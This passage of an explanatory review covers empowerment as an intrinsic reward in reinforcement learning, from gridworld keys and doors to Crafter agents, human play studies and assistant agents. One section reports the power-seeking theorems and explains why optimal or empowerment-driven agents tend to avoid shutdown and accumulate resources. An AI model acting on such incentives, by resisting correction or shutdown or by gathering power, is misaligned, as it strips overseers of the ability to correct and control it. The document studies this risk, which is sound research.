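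where the maximum is over sets of skills and how often the agent uses each, and the outer average is over skills and the states they lead to. Imagine a junction with four rooms and one reliable skill for each. An agent picking skills at random needs four attempts on average to end up in a given room, while the right skill needs one. The difference is $\log_2 4 - \log_2 1 = 2$ bits. This explains why doorways score highly, since the choice of skill there makes a large difference to how soon the agent gets to each side.

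### Does having options prepare an agent for a task?

The lower bound on how well an agent does in a random task by picking the best of its skills also has an exact form. Rewards in different states are independent, with mean zero and, in a world of $N$ states, variance $N$. If $J$ is the average reward from the best skill, then

$$J \ge \frac{I(Z; S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8,$$

where $Z$ is the skill, $S_+$ is the future state and the information is in natural units. Each bit therefore guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34.

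The guarantee is loose when there are many options. With two destinations that the agent can reach reliably, the guarantee is 0.34, but picking the better one earns the agent 0.80 on average. With 25 destinations, the guarantee is 1.6, but the agent earns 9.8.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the state with more empowerment is the better one to wait in. Ji and colleagues return to their comparison of a state with two reliable outcomes (1 bit) and a state with three unreliable ones (0.57 bits). By their measure, the three-outcome state allows better adaptation, at about 0.95 against 0.80. Part of this gap comes from the scaling, which gives the rewards a variance of 3 in the three-outcome state and 2 in the other. With equal variances, the two-outcome state is slightly better. But if each choice in the three-outcome state succeeds 80% of the time, that state allows better adaptation even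 with equal variances, although it still has only 0.66 bits.

Ji and colleagues also quantify the failure in continuous space, where distinguishable end points can lie very close together. In their example, $K$ skills lead to $K$ different points inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The agent has $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits of empowerment, but if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the best and worst skills differ in value by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. With 1,024 points within a millimetre of the centre and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has 9.9 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, choosing the best skill instead of the worst gains the agent less than 0.002 units of reward.

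When the rewards in a task distribution vary more in some directions than in others, the guarantee shrinks by the square root of the smallest variance, measured after the scaling for the number of states. For example, a key doesn't help if none of the later tasks involve the cells it opens.

To test readiness, Schneider and colleagues trained agents on empowerment alone, then retrained them to reach particular goals, covering every possible goal cell in their grid. With REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, the empowered agents learned faster than agents starting from scratch, though a horizon too short or too long reduced the benefit. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more advanced algorithm, they showed no clear improvement. The agents in both cases adjusted a single policy rather than choosing from a set of skills, so the experiment supports the general idea but doesn't test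 the theorem directly.

### Why agents with ordinary goals keep their options open

An agent with an ordinary goal will fetch a key if the goal is behind the door. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what an optimal agent would do across many possible goals. They define a state's power as the average, over a distribution of reward functions $R$, of how well the agent could do from there:

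$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest discounted reward available from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction in front keeps power from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. For a very patient agent, a choice between two states where it can stay forever has a power of 2/3, and a choice among three has 3/4.

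By this measure too, a key matters little to a patient agent that can fetch it at any time. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states are one step apart in both directions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most $1-\gamma$. The agent's states at (0,2) with and without the key are one step apart in this way, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ their power differs by at most 0.01, though a choice that the agent can't undo can change its power far more.

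The main theorems concern such choices. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to one final state and the right branch to a choice between two. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three final states. In four of them the highest reward is on the right, so a patient agent goes right. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove roughly that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. The agent doesn't need to value options for their own sake for this to hold.

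This worries safety researchers because switching an agent off usually leads to a single final state, while leaving it on keeps many others available. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most reward functions, a policy that maximises long-run average reward avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states, even those unlike the game's own score. A misbehaving system could therefore have a reason to stop people from turning it off to correct it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

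An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has a more direct incentive to avoid shutdown. After shutdown it has only one possible future, so it earns $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits at every later step. The same reward that makes it fetch the key therefore gives it a reason to avoid shutdown whenever it could earn anything by staying on.

However, gaining power is not always optimal for an agent with a goal. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one action keeps three final states available, while another leads more directly to two of those three. The first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal whenever the best final state is one of the two on the direct route, which happens two thirds of the time. Similarly, an agent with a task at the bottom of the hallway would ignore the key, while an agent seeking empowerment would still fetch it.

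The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent observes fully, and Turner and colleagues say they don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Counting rearrangements also treats them all as equally likely, though designers don't choose rewards at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the results to many other decision procedures that a designer can direct toward different goals.

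Philosophers disagree about how much these theorems show about instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorems don't establish a version of the idea strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says there is some truth in the idea, but that it is likely to predict behaviour better when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

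### Unlocking a door and breaking it

Ordinary empowerment counts every change the agent can make, whether or not it has anything to do with a task. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed it to one object at a time. Object empowerment is the largest amount of information that a sequence of $h$ actions can carry into the later state of a chosen object $O$:

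$$\mathcal{E}^h_O(s) = \max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h; S^O_{t+h} \mid s).$$

In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different states in which the agent could leave the object.

In one test of object empowerment as a reward, an agent in a 10×10 grid had to get a can to a bin. The agent could push the can, but had to walk around it to change direction. A picker tool elsewhere in the grid could hold the can and swing it round in one step. The quickest solution, at 15 steps, was to fetch the tool first. With a six-step horizon, object empowerment reached 4.3 bits next to the tool and 3.6 bits next to the can, so the reward led the agent to the tool first. With a one-step horizon, only the cells next to the can had any object empowerment.

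Every agent also received a task reward, which was a penalty for each step until the can was in the bin. With this reward alone, learning took about 37,400 episodes on average. Adding ordinary empowerment reduced this to about 31,000, and adding object empowerment to about 28,800. The extra reward therefore helped the agent find the tool sooner, but it didn't replace the task reward.

Rasheed, Polani and colleagues compared a key with an axe in *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. In their game, using a tool takes three actions. With either tool, an agent standing in front of a closed door has one bit of three-step control over it, because it can leave the door closed or clear the way. The agent still has one bit after unlocking the door, because it can close the door again, but it has none after breaking the door.

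Control over the door doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to use the axe. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent rewarded only for that control would collect a discounted total of 20 bits by standing in front of the door with the axe forever, and breaking the door would end the reward. The agent needs some other reward for going through, so the researchers put a boulder behind the door and set the task of pushing it to a marked cell. With a horizon of seven steps or more, the calculation also credits the tools with control over the boulder. Neither tool can move it, but opening the door lets the agent reach it.

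Agents with this extra reward learned the task faster than agents with only the task reward. But the researchers chose which objects counted, and they set different horizons for agents with and without the tool. In a related test with a wand, they picked the horizon that made the score peak at the wand's location. In the boulder task, they rewarded control through the axe, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that could unlock the door or break it would choose the key.

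## Gathering, building and surviving in Crafter

The experiments with keys and axes used grids small enough for a computer to list every state, but Crafter has far too many states for that. Danijar Hafner introduced this two-dimensional survival game, which resembles Minecraft, in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) to test learning agents. The player gathers wood, stone and ore, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons. Every episode has a new map and ends if the player dies. The game records 22 achievements, such as making a wooden pickaxe. Some depend on others, in a chain up to eight levels deep that ends with collecting a diamond, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

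In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, an agent unlocks seven or eight of these achievements per episode without any reward for them. Its reward is an estimate of its own empowerment, which has to be calculated without counting reachable states.

### Guessing the action from its outcome

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes empowerment by going through every action sequence and every state. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) point out in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that with $N$ actions, a horizon of $K$ steps and $S$ states, the amount of computation grows as $N^K S^2$. Crafter has 17 actions, which gives about two trillion sequences of ten steps. The number of states can be even larger. An agent that sees the world as a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

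Mohamed and Rezende avoided the enumeration by writing the mutual information the other way round:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s).$$

Here $H(A \mid s)$ is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the outcome, and $H(A \mid S', s)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate, but a neural network can learn to guess the action from the outcome. If $q(a \mid s, s')$ is the probability the network gives to action $a$, then

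$$I(A;S' \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A \mid s, S')\big].$$

Bad guesses only lower the right-hand side, so on average the estimate is never too high. In the lamp example, the switch works 90% of the time and the agent pushes it each way half the time. An untrained network gives each push a probability of 0.5, so the estimate is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. A network that gives 0.9 to the push matching the lamp reaches the true value of 0.53 bits, while an overconfident network that gives it 0.99 reaches only 0.32 bits.

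The estimate needs examples of actions and their outcomes, but no model of the world. The method, now known as VIM, alternates between training the guesser and shifting towards action sequences the guesser can recognise. In mazes with at most 400 states, its estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, even though it worked from images. In a grid with a key and a door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. Another agent used bricks to wall itself off from flowing lava.

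Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tried a simpler estimate of empowerment in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*. They trained one network to predict the next observation from the current one, and another that also received the action. The agent's bonus was how much knowing the action improved the prediction. Adding this bonus to a task reward cut the average learning time in a set of three connected rooms from 6.7 million steps to 670,000, but a novelty bonus cut it to 330,000. In a grid with a key and a locked door, neither bonus made a significant difference. In a third grid, with a key behind one door and a goal behind another, agents learned fastest with the empowerment-like bonus.

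### Skills as a way to measure a state

VIM considers action sequences fixed in advance, which are useless in Crafter once a zombie appears. *Scaling Empowered Agents* presents a method called SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), which uses skills that can react to events. The network must now identify which skill the agent was following from a later state.

A family of skill-learning methods already works this way. They reward the agent whenever the classifier identifies its skill, so the agent learns to make each skill lead somewhere recognisably different. They usually start every episode from about the same place, and they maximise effective empowerment there. SEE also uses the skills to measure the potential empowerment of other states. If the classifier can tell many skills apart when they start from a given state, the agent has many options there.

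SEE therefore trains two policies, a potential policy that looks for good starting points and a skill policy that carries out the skills. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The potential policy acts for 100 steps and reaches what the researchers call the switch state.
2. SEE draws a skill at random, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode, which is up to 900 steps in Crafter.
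3. The classifier practises identifying skills from the states they started in and the states they led to.
4. The skill policy learns from the classifier's scores.
5. SEE estimates the empowerment of a state by averaging the expected scores of eight random skills started there. The potential policy receives this estimate as its reward.

The classifier has a deliberately simple form. It places every state on a learned map $\phi$, and each skill $z$ is a direction on that map, with 16 dimensions in Crafter. Its score is

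$$f(s_0, s_+, z) = \tfrac{1}{\tau}\, z \cdot \big(\phi(s_+) - \phi(s_0)\big),$$

where $s_0$ is the start, $s_+$ is a later state and $\tau$ is a constant. The score is high when the agent has moved in the skill's direction. The skill policy's reward for reaching state $s'$ is

$$r = f(s_0, s', z) - \lambda \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s_0, s', z_j)},$$

where the $K = 1024$ skills in the sum are the one in use and 1,023 random others. At $\lambda = 1$, an outcome earns a high reward only if it fits the agent's own skill much better than it fits the others. This version gives the lower bound on empowerment, and it can't exceed $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. At $\lambda = 0$, the agent earns more simply by travelling further in the right direction on the map, which encourages exploration. SEE keeps $\lambda$ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raises it to 1 over the next 50%, and leaves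 it there.

The estimate depends on what the agent has learned to do so far, so a state that would offer a better-trained agent many options scores low until the skill policy has discovered some of them. The switch addresses this by making the agent practise skills in the places the potential policy reaches. When the researchers trained the two policies separately, both from the usual starting position, the potential policy no longer found good positions reliably and collected few achievements in Crafter.

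### What the agent did

The researchers used Craftax-Classic, a reimplementation of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. Instead of an image, the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and condition. They trained five agents independently and tested each in 128 new worlds, where the agents averaged seven to eight achievements per episode.

The best earlier result for an agent with only an intrinsic reward was about 5.5, from C-TeC (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Temporal Representations for Exploration*). C-TeC rewards the agent for being in situations that add little information about where it will be later, beyond where it generally goes. This favours states with varied futures, but unlike empowerment, it doesn't measure whether the agent can choose among them.

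The researchers describe SEE as having the same amount of training, but it isn't clear that it did. Their main text gives one billion steps, while their list of settings gives two billion, plus 0.9 extra simulator steps per step to train the classifier. They also didn't run any earlier empowerment method in Crafter, so the experiment doesn't show how SEE compares with VIM there.

In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword before the switch. From that same point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep or defeat an enemy. Agents also learned to dodge and kill enemies, since death ends an agent's empowerment just as shutdown does. For comparison, an agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive learned to survive, but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

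In the most striking behaviour, an agent surrounded itself with crafting tables and plants at night, when enemies appear. The researchers call this a house. The evidence is much weaker than for the achievement counts, since each example of tool use, building or fighting comes from a single training run. The researchers show selected episodes of building from the other four runs, but they don't report how often agents build shelters or whether the shelters prevent deaths. Placing a table also uses wood, so some of the building could be a side effect of skills that spend materials in different ways.

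In tests of $\lambda$, agents trained with $\lambda = 1$ throughout unlocked far fewer achievements. Agents trained with $\lambda = 0$ throughout unlocked more than nine, but their reward was no longer a lower bound on empowerment. The agents that did best were therefore not maximising a valid estimate of empowerment, and the push to explore probably explains a good part of SEE's success.

### Choosing which changes count

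In Crafter, the classifier's only input is 12 numbers that give the agent's stock of each material and tool. Both policies observe everything else, but the agent gets no credit for changing it directly. The researchers excluded health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would need, for example, a skill for reducing its health.

This choice points the agent at most of what the game counts as progress. Twelve of the 22 achievements consist of obtaining a material or making a tool, and another four consist of placing something made from those materials. The designers didn't, however, tell the agent that a table needs wood or that a pickaxe is useful for mining stone. An agent rewarded for control over the whole game state might behave quite differently.

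The choice matters a lot in the researchers' experiments with simulated robots. The ant is a four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball, and the gripper has three blocks in a corner of its play area.

| Robot | Variables that count | Where the potential policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42, including its joints and the ball | Middle of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
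| Ant | The ball's position | The ball | Kick or dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper | The positions of the blocks | Behind the blocks | Knock them in different directions |

The ant's kicking is better evidence than its walk to the ball that the choice of variables changed its behaviour. In that version, the ball started in the middle of the arena and the ant started most of the way to it.

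Counting every variable can also reward meaningless movements, because end points in a continuous space can be almost identical but still distinguishable. The ant could score highly by standing still and holding one knee at a slightly different angle for each skill. The researchers reduce this problem by adding random noise to the states the classifier sees, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the ant. The classifier can then barely distinguish two skills that end 0.001 apart, but it can still easily distinguish two that end 0.5 apart.

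The simple map-based classifier also helps. When all 42 variables counted, replacing it with a more flexible one raised the ant's estimated empowerment, but the ant explored less and ended up further from the middle. When only the ball counted, the skills moved the ball through 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training with the flexible classifier, compared with 539 with the original. A higher estimate can therefore come with less control over anything a person would care about, so the researchers also measured things like the distance to the ball.

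A similar problem affects how the classifier uses the starting state. In Crafter, the researchers copy the switch state and run new skills from the copies, so that the starting state gives no clue about the skill. This matches the definition of empowerment, but it requires a simulator that can be copied. When they did this with all 42 of the ant's variables, the classifier overfitted to small details and the potential policy barely moved. For the robots, they therefore let the classifier learn from pairs of states anywhere along a skill's path. The first state in a pair may then reveal the skill, for example if the ant is already running east, so this version departs somewhat from the definition. In Crafter, this version made the empowerment estimate collapse, even though the agent still unlocked many achievements.

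Learning from images would remove the need to choose a representation, as Mohamed and Rezende had hoped, only if the agent should take account of everything it can see. In Crafter, that would include the player's health, which the game displays on the screen and SEE leaves out for good reasons.

### Where earlier estimates failed

VIM and Latent-GCE, the method that balanced a pendulum using a linear approximation, both did badly on the robot tasks. VIM was unstable and hardly moved the ant. Latent-GCE also left the ant standing still when all 42 variables counted. When only the ball counted, the ant sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the ant should have less control over it. With both methods, the gripper disturbed the blocks but didn't stay near them.

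One likely reason is that both methods measure control by fixed sequences of actions, 30 steps long for VIM and 100 for Latent-GCE. A walking robot has to keep correcting its balance, so random sequences show little about what it could do with practice. Latent-GCE also needs examples of many action sequences from the states where empowerment is high, and an agent that never reaches those states doesn't collect them.

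A weakness of this comparison is that the researchers wrote their own versions of both methods, because neither had complete public code. Their version of Latent-GCE found the upright position of a pendulum, as the original had, which suggests that it was reasonably faithful. Their version of VIM failed even on the pendulum, which is consistent with what *Scaling Empowered Agents* concludes from the earlier comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

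### Stairs, bridges and dams

Agents were reshaping their surroundings to gain empowerment long before Crafter. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents in a small world of earth blocks, where they could move, pick up a block, and place or destroy it. Empowerment depended only on the locations an agent could reach. With 12 actions and a 15-step horizon, there are about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so the agent simulated 1,000 random ones and counted the different locations where they ended. It then took the action that led to the highest count.

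Random sampling again gives a lower bound. If one sequence in a thousand reaches a place, that place has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample. Places with many routes to them are more likely to appear, so the estimate favours options that are hard to block.

The structures an agent built depended on how it could move. An agent that could climb a single block would dig into the ground and build staircases, while one that could fly cleared blocks out of its way. An agent that could do neither usually stayed put, because digging down would have trapped it. Staying put kept its score high, since the score counted the places it could still reach by digging.

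In another world, a stream of lava cut agents off from most of the land. They usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed. Each step raised an agent's estimated empowerment, so it could build a bridge by choosing one action at a time. When lava spread across the ground, agents made small islands, dug covered caves or stopped the flow with dams and trenches. None died in about 50 trials, although the reward had no term for death.

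These agents had an exact simulator of a world without chance events, while SEE's agent had to learn how to act from experience. But it is easier to tell why the agents in the block world built things. Their empowerment counted only the locations they could reach, so a staircase or bridge was valuable because it let them reach more places. Salge and colleagues suggested that agents would build other kinds of structures if the blocks around them also counted.

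### Do people play for empowerment?

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of empowerment in how people play Crafter. They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older, who played a slightly simplified version for up to 20 minutes. The players saw the controls but no goals or score.

From each player's record, the researchers calculated the variety of situations the player had been in, the information gained from new events, and empowerment. Players with more variety and more empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements, possibly because a player can gain plenty of information by trying actions that have no effect. Variety rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an artificial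 agent might do best by seeking variety early and empowerment later.

Their measure of empowerment differs from SEE's reward. They calculated one-step empowerment for each situation from what the player had tried, treating untried actions as having random results, and summed the values over all situations. A player's total therefore grows as they learn what their actions do, wherever they are standing. The situations also included the player's inventory, which most achievements change, so a player who unlocks achievements for any reason will tend to score well.

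The correlation therefore doesn't show that people were trying to maximise empowerment. Many already knew what to do, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. Some children also set themselves goals, such as getting meat or stone. Among the ten children who talked enough for their speech to be analysed, the more often a child voiced goals, the more achievements they tended to unlock. Somewhat more direct evidence comes from an earlier study, cited by Lidayan and colleagues, of Little Alchemy, a game about combining elements. Players seemed to prefer actions that opened up more possibilities later.

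People also learned from far less experience. Twenty minutes of play is about 6,000 game steps, while SEE's agents trained for at least a billion.

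## Opening a door for another agent

The agents described so far collected tools and opened paths for their own use. Some of the first attempts to make an agent do this for someone else came from research on video games. Many games give the player a companion, a computer-controlled ally that usually follows a script. Scripts fail when a game generates its own levels or rules, because nobody wrote instructions for those situations. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) wanted an unscripted companion that would protect the player, stay close enough to be useful and look after itself.

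### A companion that counts the player's options

On every turn, their companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

$$0.5\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}}.$$

The first two terms are the player's and the companion's empowerment. The third, transfer empowerment, is the most information that the companion's actions can carry into what the player perceives. The researchers call the weighted sum coupled empowerment, and they found the weights by experiment. The companion has a model of the game and doesn't learn anything. It uses the model to simulate each of its possible actions and the replies of the enemies and the player, then computes empowerment two moves ahead from the resulting states.

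The test game is a small dungeon crawler in which characters take turns to move, shoot or wait. In the first scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. A dead player has zero bits of empowerment, so the companion kills the enemy if the player's empowerment has any positive weight. At a weight of zero, the companion has no reason to do this, because its own sensors don't register the player's health.

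In a second scenario, the player leaves a room through a narrow corridor. A companion maximising only its own empowerment stays in the middle of the room, because the corridor leaves it few ways to move. Transfer empowerment is high only where the companion can affect the player, so giving it a weight of at least 0.3 makes the companion follow the player through the corridor. The companion also tends to walk diagonally behind or ahead of the player, because standing directly in front would block one of the player's moves.

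In the hardest scenario, one enemy threatens the player and another threatens the companion. If the player would survive being hit, the companion first dodges, kills the player's attacker, and then deals with its own. If the player has only one health point left, the companion saves the player and dies.

The researchers had to make two changes to get this behaviour. In most games, a character with one health point can do everything a healthy one can, so an injury reduces empowerment only if it kills. The companion therefore ignored threats to the player unless it looked far enough ahead to foresee the player's death. The researchers changed the companion's model so that a character with health $h$ out of a maximum $h_{\max}$ succeeds in an action with probability $h/h_{\max}$ and otherwise does nothing. For a player with five distinct moves (including standing still), losing half its health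 then reduces one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 1 bit.

The other repair made the companion trust the player. The companion had treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it kept out of the player's line of fire. The researchers removed from its predictions any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero.

Guckelsberger and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that the player's goals guide the companion through the player's empowerment. The formula has no term for those goals, and the model assumes the player acts at random. The nearest thing to a goal is that the player's sensors register whether the game is running, won or lost, but the calculation treats winning and losing as just two different outcomes. They also tested the companion in only a few scenarios, built to test particular duties, and did not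 study whether people liked playing with it.

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) used the same kind of coupling but reversed the sign of the reward, so the agents minimised the player's empowerment and acted as enemies instead of companions.

### An alternative to Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed a similar combination for real robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. A robot can't apply such rules without knowing what counts as "harm", and lawyers argue about that word even among themselves. Salge and Polani suggested replacing each law with a quantity a robot could compute. The person's empowerment stands in for the first law and the robot's own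 for the third. For the second, they used transfer empowerment from the person to the robot,

$$\max_{p(a_{\text{person}})} I(A_{\text{person}}; S'_{\text{robot}} \mid s),$$

which is high when the person's actions make a predictable difference to what the robot senses.

In one example, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't damage the robot. A map shows the person's empowerment for every position of the robot. Empowerment is highest where the robot's body blocks the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low where the robot is right beside the person and in the way, and it doesn't vary where the robot is far from both the person and the beam. The peak at the beam is pronounced only while the person is near it. A robot following this map would clear the way when someone could use it, without a rule about lasers or any information about where the person was going.

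Salge and Polani reverse the direction of transfer empowerment used in the game. They argue that control over a shared variable is limited, so a robot rewarded for its influence on a person could gain by taking control away from them. In their example, a robot switches off when a person comes too close. Near that distance, the person gains control over where the robot ends up, and the robot loses that control.

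This is still far from obedience. Salge and Polani note that the calculation doesn't depend on which response the robot gives to each of the person's actions, as long as the response is consistent. A robot that always goes the opposite way from where the person points scores as well as one that goes where the person points. The person could learn to steer either robot, as Salge and Polani intend, but the reward is no higher for the one that is easier to understand.

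The proposal has other acknowledged limits. The robot has to recognise people and model what they can perceive and do. It also has to look far enough ahead. A short horizon is suited to stopping someone from falling into a pit, but not to a restriction whose benefits come years later, such as an environmental law. The proposal is intended as a heuristic rather than a complete account of ethical behaviour. The maps come from simple simulations in which the robot already had a model of the person.

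### Three measures of choice

A robot that has to simulate everything a person could do needs a good model of the person and of the world. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that instead learns by trial and error to help another agent, which they call the leader. The assistant isn't told the leader's goal and receives no reward when the leader reaches it. Its reward is the amount of choice the leader has, roughly the number of states the leader can reach.

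They define choice in three ways. All three use the leader's policy $\pi_L$, which is assumed to be partly random, so that the leader usually takes the actions it values most but sometimes takes others. Let $S_{t+n}$ be the state $n$ steps after the current state $s$. Discrete choice is the number of states with a positive probability:

$$DC_n(s) = \big|\{s' : P(S_{t+n} = s' \mid \pi_L, s) > 0\}\big|.$$

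This is easy to interpret but hard to compute in a large world, and it gives a state that the leader reaches once in a million attempts the same weight as one it reaches every day. Entropic choice takes the probabilities into account:

$$EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid \pi_L, s).$$

Entropic choice can't exceed $\log_2 DC_n(s)$, and equals it when all the reachable states are equally likely. If the leader can end up in four rooms but goes to one 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, its discrete choice is 4, but its entropic choice is only 0.24 bits out of a possible 2.

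Immediate choice is the simplest. It looks one step ahead and assumes that every action leads to a different state. The uncertainty about the next state is then the same as the uncertainty about the next action, so

$$IC(s) = H(\pi_L(\cdot \mid s)).$$

Computing this requires evaluating the leader's action probabilities only once, which makes it practical in larger games. But the assumption fails wherever two actions have the same result. In the corner of a grid, a leader that picks its five moves equally often has 2.32 bits of immediate choice but only 1.37 bits of one-step entropic choice, because two of the moves run into walls.

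### Leaving out the assistant's own variety

These formulas need a correction when there are two agents. The state includes the assistant's position, so the assistant could raise the entropy of future states just by wandering. Suppose the leader is locked in a closet while the assistant stands outside in an open space, choosing among five moves at random. The next state has 2.32 bits of entropy, even though the leader has no choice.

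Counting only the leader's position would not fix this. Suppose the leader always walks towards a door and the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to open it. The leader is then equally likely to end up on either side, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its position, all of which comes from the assistant's coin toss.

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore measure the uncertainty that remains once the assistant's actions are known. If $A$ is the sequence of actions that the assistant takes during the $n$ steps, then

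$$EC_n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid A, \pi_L, s) = H(S_{t+n}, A \mid \pi_L, s) - H(A \mid \pi_L, s).$$

The subtraction removes the randomness of the assistant's own behaviour, which leaves zero bits in both examples. The assistant can still earn more than zero by opening the door and keeping it open if the leader sometimes goes through and sometimes doesn't, because the remaining variety then comes from the leader.

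### How choice differs from empowerment

Conditioning on the assistant's actions doesn't remove randomness from other sources. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that the leader's own actions don't explain, but entropic choice doesn't. Suppose a leader is on ice so slippery that it slides in one of four random directions whatever it does. It has 2 bits of entropic choice and no empowerment. An assistant rewarded for entropic choice would have no reason to spread sand on the ice, and might make more ice.

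Entropic choice also leaves out the maximum over ways of acting, so it depends on the leader's actual policy. In a deterministic world where the assistant's actions are fixed, it equals the leader's effective empowerment. A leader that always takes the same route therefore has no choice by any of the three measures, however many doors are open, so its policy has to be partly random.

It also means that a leader with a clear purpose can look worse off than one without. In an open cell, a leader that picks its five moves equally often has 2.32 bits of immediate choice. One that heads for its goal 96% of the time, and takes each of the other four moves 1% of the time, has 0.32 bits, even though both can go to the same places. The assistant's reward would rise if it could make the second leader less sure which way to go, for instance by hiding the goal.

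An assistant needs less information to estimate the leader's choice than to compute the leader's empowerment. To compute empowerment, it must know which actions the leader has and be able to try them in a simulator, as in Assistance via Empowerment, the earlier method that Franzmeyer and colleagues used as a baseline. It can estimate discrete or entropic choice by watching where the leader goes. Immediate choice takes less computation but requires the leader's action probabilities, which a designer can read directly from a trained program but not from a person.

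### Holding a switch

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested these measures in small gridworlds. They trained the leader to go to an apple, then froze its policy while the assistant trained. The assistant used Q-learning to maximise the discounted sum of the leader's future choice.

In the Door grid, a closed door separates the leader from its apple. The switch that opens the door is on the assistant's side, only the assistant can operate it, and the door closes as soon as the assistant steps off. So the assistant must walk to the switch and stay there while the leader goes through. The assistant did this when it had a long horizon and a high discount factor, but with a short horizon and a low discount factor it did not coordinate with the leader, and the leader failed to reach the apple.

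A simplified version shows why both settings matter. Suppose there are eight cells on each side of the door, and the horizon is long enough for the leader to reach any cell that isn't closed off. With the door shut, the leader can end up in eight cells, or 3 bits if they are equally likely. With the door open, it can end up in sixteen, or 4 bits. The assistant therefore gets one extra bit of reward for each step it stands on the switch. With a one-step horizon, opening the door makes no difference until the leader is directly in front of the door.

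The discount factor matters because the assistant has to walk to the switch first. If the switch is six steps away, the first extra bit is worth 0.53 bits to an assistant with a discount factor of 0.9, but only a millionth of a bit at 0.1. A perfect planner might still go, since there is no penalty for walking, but an agent learning from experience would have trouble noticing such a small difference.

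In this grid, the leader can never operate the switch itself, so it depends on the assistant to reach anything beyond the door. Long horizons therefore don't hide the value of the door as they hid the value of a key.

The assistant also gives up its own freedom of movement by staying on the switch, and its reward includes nothing to offset that loss. A companion maximising coupled empowerment would have to weigh the player's gain against its own loss.

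### Why the assistant can help without knowing the goal

Holding the switch was useful because the apple was behind the door, but the assistant would have had the same reason to hold it wherever the apple was. In the simplified version, the leader can reach eight of the sixteen cells when the door is closed and all sixteen when it is open. Opening the door makes no difference if the goal is on the leader's side, but if the goal is equally likely to be in any cell, it raises the chance that the leader can reach it from 50% to 100%.

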